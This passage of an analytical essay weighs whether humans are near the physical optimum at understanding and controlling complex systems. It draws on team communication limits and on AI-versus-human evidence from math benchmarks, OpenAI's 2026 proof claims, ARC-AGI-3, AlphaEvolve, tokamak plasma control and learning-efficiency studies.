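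Deutsch's claim requires that one person, with enough time and help, could understand any system as a whole, but not that anyone already does. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, another forum post, makes a weaker claim, about human civilisation instead of individuals. Its author can't think of anything useful that a superintelligence could do but civilisation could *never* do, whereas chimpanzees will never launch a rocket. For this claim, it would be enough for different people to understand the parts and connections. But being unable to think of an example is weak evidence, since a chimpanzee couldn't have thought of a rocket.

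Control alone doesn't support either version, because a group can control something none of its members understand. But people don't need universality to run technology well. A team that keeps a power station running safely at full output may be close to the task ceiling even if nobody in it could explain the whole plant. Understanding matters more when something happens that no procedure covers.

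### Communication as a limit

Adding people to a team adds knowledge and working hours, but they also have to keep each other informed. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour a week keeping up with each colleague. A team of $n$ people then has

$$n\left(40-\frac{n-1}{2}\right)$$

hours left for the work itself. Ten people have 355 hours and 40 people have 820, but 80 people have only 40 hours between them.

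Organisations avoid this by dividing people into groups. If the 80 people form eight teams of ten, and only the team leaders keep in touch with other teams, they have 2,812 hours left for work. This is one reason companies need managers. Harrison reports that when Google tried to do without middle managers in 2002, programmers took their questions and personal disputes to Larry Page, who ran the company, and Google soon brought the managers back.

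But when teams communicate through their leaders, an engineer's warning about another team's part has to pass through two leaders to reach the right person. If each of the three conversations has a 90% chance of getting the point across, only about 73% of warnings arrive. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had recommended against launching in such cold weather because the rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. The official inquiry found that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about this recommendation. Miton also lists Challenger among disasters involving failures of coordination.

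Language is also slow. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. If each carried ten bits per second, Zheng and Meister's figure for a cortical neuron, together they could carry up to 2 billion bits per second, about 50 million times as much as speech. Many fibres probably carry overlapping information, which would make the real ratio smaller. Even so, two people can't share a half-formed idea nearly as fully as two halves of a brain can. *Are Human Brains Universal?* argues that an AI system running many lines of thought at once could combine them without putting each one into words.

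Teams can get around the limits of one brain more easily when a problem can be divided. One team can design a pump and another its motor if they agree on the speed, the power and the size of the shaft, which they can communicate in a few numbers. A team can also spend years on a design and write everything down. But when a fault depends on ten measurements, each in a different person's head, somebody has to bring them together, and in an emergency there may be time for only a few sentences.

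## Comparisons with AI systems in research, engineering and control

If each member of a team knows one of ten measurements, they can share them only by talking, whereas a computer can receive all ten at once. Only a test can show whether the computer then makes a better diagnosis. Suppose the best engineers take 20 minutes to find a certain kind of fault and a machine takes two under the same conditions. The physical optimum for that job is then two minutes or less, so the engineers are far from it.

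The best time a biological brain could achieve might still be 19 minutes, or it might be three. But if people can learn a machine's methods and improve, as Go professionals did, the machine's success shows that they had not been using their brains as well as they could.

Hardly any published comparisons are this well controlled. Some test ordinary volunteers instead of experts, and in others the machine uses far more money or computing power than the people do.

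### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote the hardest part, Tier 4, to resemble research. Every problem has a definite answer that a program can check, so nobody has to judge a proof.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. A few months later, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in early 2026. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for its model GPT-6 Astra. LLM Reference, a site that collects test results, lists a run later that month in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem.

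The last two scores are for a corrected set of 43 problems. In June 2026 Epoch revised FrontierMath to deal with errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers, so some answers earlier marked wrong may have been right.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch used before the revision, along with their solutions. If its models had learned those answers in training, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch had kept secret. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20, though the difference could be chance.

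Human performance is harder to measure. The author of each problem knew the answer, so people collectively score 100%. No single mathematician would come close, because the problems cover too many specialities. In 2025 Epoch gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 problems from the easier tiers. The average team solved 19% of them, and the teams together solved 35%. The best models therefore have far more breadth and speed than any person, but the Tier 4 answers they have found were all already known to someone.

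### Proofs that nobody had found

Problems that people have tried and failed to solve are a better test of the physical optimum. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions advances on such problems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI has published the most. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) announced hundreds of results from a model the company hadn't released.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately. On average, each result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive version of OpenAI's chatbot.

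For many of the results, OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A proof that passes has no gaps in its logic, but people still have to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because a careless translation can make a conjecture provable for a reason unrelated to the mathematics. For example, Lean's whole numbers don't go below zero, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 unless the programmer chooses a different kind of number.

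Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have a Lean version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign in one of them, and revised 14 others. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but worries about those without a Lean version.

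The checks on OpenAI's other results vary just as much. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and in September a solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three further claims on 26 October. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve certain problems.

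| Claimed results, 2026 | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Ten long-open problems (August) | All ten proofs in Lean, with no gaps |
| Navier–Stokes (September) | A Lean proof, which doesn't match the written one |
| 372 groups of results (6 October) | All manuscripts, with Lean versions of about 42% of main results |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October) | The model's written output |
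| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (26 October) | Nothing yet, because OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof |

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The August results are the firmest evidence in the table. According to Quartz (2026), each of the ten problems had been open for at least ten years. Mathematicians had years to use the published knowledge that went into the model but didn't find these proofs. Only a few people may have worked on some of the problems, but people are evidently still well below the physical optimum at finding proofs.

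However, counting only successes exaggerates the gap. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups settled one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too.

Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this difficulty in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list in advance. They chose 68 open problems from a collection associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each AI system $300 per problem to produce a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). People score zero on this list only because Bloom picked it from problems that were still open, which excluded the many Erdős problems that people had already solved. Comparing the two scores is therefore not a fair test of people against AI either.

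AI systems can also find proofs that mathematicians struggle to understand. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Part of the difficulty is bad writing, which OpenAI has promised to improve. It is too early to know how much difficulty will remain once somebody has explained the proofs properly.

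### Learning a game without instructions

An engineer who takes over an unfamiliar machine without a manual has to find out what the controls do before she can use them. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's tests, is a simplified version of this situation. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 such games, each with several levels that build on earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

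About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means only that each game met this standard. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If the median person who completes a level needs $h$ actions and an AI system needs $a$, its score for the level is

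$$S=\left(\min\left\{1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right\}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes 20 actions where the median person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a level the system fails to complete scores zero.

| Time (2026) | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
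| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The July scores come from The Decoder and the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All are for 55 games that the public can't see.

The two September scores differ because the model retained more information between moves in one set-up than in the other. A language model plays through a program that shows it the grid and passes on its moves. In the standard set-up, the model relies on notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

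OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed how much the test program's settings can affect a model's score. At the time, the official program deleted the model's reasoning after every move and discarded the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

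The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because they remember what they were thinking a minute ago, but the standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% even though the set-ups were different. According to the same article, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so remembering helped it far more than thinking longer did.

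The forum user momom2 had called the original comparison "basically p-hacking", because the designers selected games that people could solve and then measured AI against those who had solved them. This is a reasonable complaint about the March scores, but choosing games that suit people also makes the later scores more impressive.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. This challenges the belief of Chollet, who helped design the test, that people are already close to the best possible efficiency at acquiring skills. By his own organisation's measure, the median successful person could have used about half as many actions. He could reply that his definition also takes account of a learner's earlier experience, and that Astra had far more of it.

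The comparison still favours Astra in a few ways. The human baseline is the median member of the public, so the test doesn't show how Astra compares with the best human players or with people who solve such puzzles for a living. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions affect the score, however long the system reasons between them. Astra's 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game plus a small bonus.

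The games also leave out much of what makes a power station difficult to run. Nothing in them moves until the player acts, whereas a boiler's water level keeps falling while the operator thinks. The same action in the same state of a game also always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't prove it has general human-level intelligence.

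### Faster code and better algorithms

In one engineering test, Anthropic gives its models working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, made it about three times as fast on average, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made it about 52 times as fast.

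A person who repeated the fourfold gain every eight hours would match the model in three eight-hour days, since $4^3$ is 64, though she probably couldn't keep up that rate because the easy improvements come first. But nobody has published what the best engineers can achieve in a week, so the task shows that the model is fast, but not whether its code is better than what they could write. The result also comes from the company that sells the model.

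Outsiders can check a new algorithm more easily. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to suggest changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Its discoveries include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers).

The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, once to 2 × 2 blocks and once within them, reduces the 4 × 4 case to 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

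Anyone can confirm this by expanding the formulas. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version that also avoided the complex numbers AlphaEvolve's method needed. The saving grows when a program repeatedly divides large matrices into blocks. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it reduces the number of multiplications from $49^5$, about 282 million, to $48^5$, about 255 million. Additions and moving data also take time, so the gain in speed is smaller in practice.

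Mathematicians had missed this method for 56 years, so they were below the physical optimum, but not far below it in this case, since AlphaEvolve saved one multiplication in 49. A method with only 46 was already known for ordinary numbers, although it can't be applied to blocks. DeepMind reported a similarly small gain in a real system, where AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. That is worth a lot of money to Google, but an operator within 0.7% of the best known result could reasonably be called near-optimal.

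A claim about chip design shows why independent checks are necessary. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a system trained by trial and error could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours, as well as human experts or better. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from the published description and reported in 2023 that older software often produced better layouts. Google replied that Kahng's group had skipped an essential stage of training and used much less computing power. The system evidently works, since Google has used it for several generations of its own chips, but how far it surpasses the best engineers using the best conventional software is still disputed.

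### Controlling a plasma

Fusion researchers heat hydrogen until it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and use magnetic fields to keep it away from the walls. In a *tokamak*, the plasma forms a ring. A ring with a tall, narrow cross-section holds its heat better than one with a round cross-section, but it is unstable because any drift up or down grows. Suppose the drift doubles every 5 milliseconds. It would grow by a factor of $2^{40}$, about a trillion, in the 0.2 seconds a person takes to react, but by only 1.4% in a tenth of a millisecond.

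No one can steer such a plasma by hand, so engineers design automatic controllers. They usually start by calculating the coil currents that should produce the desired shape. Separate feedback controllers then correct the plasma's height, its distance from the centre and its current. A further controller estimates the shape in real time and adjusts the coils. The engineers must keep these controllers from working against each other, and often have to redo much of the work for a new shape.

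In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne replaced most of this with one neural network. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to raise its score. The network took 92 measurements as input and set the voltages of 19 coils. A simulator calculated how the plasma would respond, and the network's score depended on how closely the plasma matched the target shape, position and current. After training the network on many simulated attempts, the researchers connected it to the real tokamak, where it set new voltages 10,000 times per second.

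The network held the plasma in several shapes without further training. In one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for the full 0.2 seconds of the test. A conventional controller had to start each discharge before the network took over.

The new method mainly saved design work, and the first network didn't fully match the human-designed controllers. In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, wrote that reinforcement learning still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional feedback control. They reduced its errors in the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulations and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less.

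Later work has tackled the harder problem of keeping the magnetic field inside a plasma from tearing and reconnecting, which lets heat escape and can end the discharge. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues described a controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego that predicts tearing a few hundred milliseconds ahead. It adjusts the heating beams and the plasma's shape to keep the pressure high and the estimated risk of tearing below a set limit. A Chinese group has trained a controller for the HL-3 tokamak in a simulator learned from earlier discharges. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a partnership to develop control software for SPARC, a tokamak then under construction.

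People are very far from the physical optimum at controlling a plasma directly, but a comparison with any fast circuit would show that. It is more interesting to compare controllers that engineers design with controllers that a program learns. The gap between these is much smaller, and the learned controllers don't always perform better.

### Research questions without a right answer

Proofs, fast code and plasma shapes all have a score that a computer can calculate. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues studied research without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

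Two cases are a very small sample, and authors may prefer research that resembles their own. Stronger models have also appeared since. Still, the failure fits the rest of the evidence. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's models can automate a field if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. There is no such feedback for choosing which question matters, noticing that a result is uninteresting, or choosing an alloy that has to last ten years.

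METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take people 16 hours, so the horizon doesn't mean it can take over two days of an engineer's work. If a job required five such tasks in a row to succeed, the model would finish it about 3% of the time. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR defines the horizon by how long people take, so the measure can show that a machine works faster or more cheaply than people, but not that it does something they can't.

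People also remain much better at some kinds of perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is a test with 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who has unspoken authority in a room. According to the Russian report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. In 94% of the wrong answers that the researchers analysed, the model had missed something in the picture, and in 5% its reasoning was faulty. Longer reasoning didn't help. An operator who notices that a pump looks wrong relies on this kind of perception.

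### Learning from little data

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. The models learned far more facts than any child knows, but children learn language from perhaps a hundred-thousandth as many words.

Some of the difference in learning speed between people and AI systems comes from prior knowledge. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game, then changed its appearance but not its rules, so that players could no longer recognize ladders, enemies and keys. The average time to finish the game rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. People learn a new game quickly largely because they already know a lot about objects, whether from evolution or from childhood.

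In some settings, machines now match people who get the same amount of practice. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, a program that learned each of 26 Atari video games from the equivalent of two hours of play. It started with no knowledge of objects, and on the median game it scored 109% of what a human tester had achieved after similar practice. More recently, Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than people did.

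Whether people are better learners depends on whether prior training counts. Astra needs less experience than people do with an unfamiliar game, but only after very long training. For an operator facing a new fault, only the experience needed with that fault may matter. If nobody has written about a plant and no one can simulate it, the long training may not help much, and a person's ability to learn from three or four examples could be decisive. For such plants, nobody has refuted or demonstrated Towell's view that human brains are near the optimum at learning from few examples.

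### What the machines owe to people

One might object that AI systems don't really outperform people, because they learned from people's work and run on computers that people built. *ARC-AGI-3* describes even the latest reasoning models as "bottlenecked by human intelligence". In a more specific dispute, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

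If the accusation were true, the Navier–Stokes proof would be weaker evidence that the model can do what people can't, since people had done part of the work. The objection that people contributed is weaker in general, because the physical optimum covers every physical system, whatever its origin. Cranes, for example, show that people are not close to the physical limit for lifting, even though people built them.

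Human engineers depend on inherited knowledge too. If learning from others disqualified the machine, it would disqualify them as well.

A machine that learns from people isn't limited to their level either. The ten August proofs weren't in the model's training data, and AlphaGo Zero reached its strength without human games. DeepMind's plasma controller didn't learn by imitating the engineers' controllers, but it did learn in a simulator that people had written, with rewards that people had chosen. A mistake in the simulator or the rewards would have carried over to the real tokamak, where the network would have controlled the plasma precisely but toward the wrong target.

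The objection works better as a point about what counts as a person's performance. If AI is a tool like a calculator, then an engineer who uses Astra has all of Astra's abilities, and people with tools are by definition as good as the best machine. The claim that people are near the optimum would then be almost empty, unless we ask what the engineer adds. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, people had to supply the judgement that the finished research wasn't good enough. In the August proofs, people seem to have supplied mainly the questions and the published mathematics, and in October some mathematicians doubted that people had thought of all the questions.
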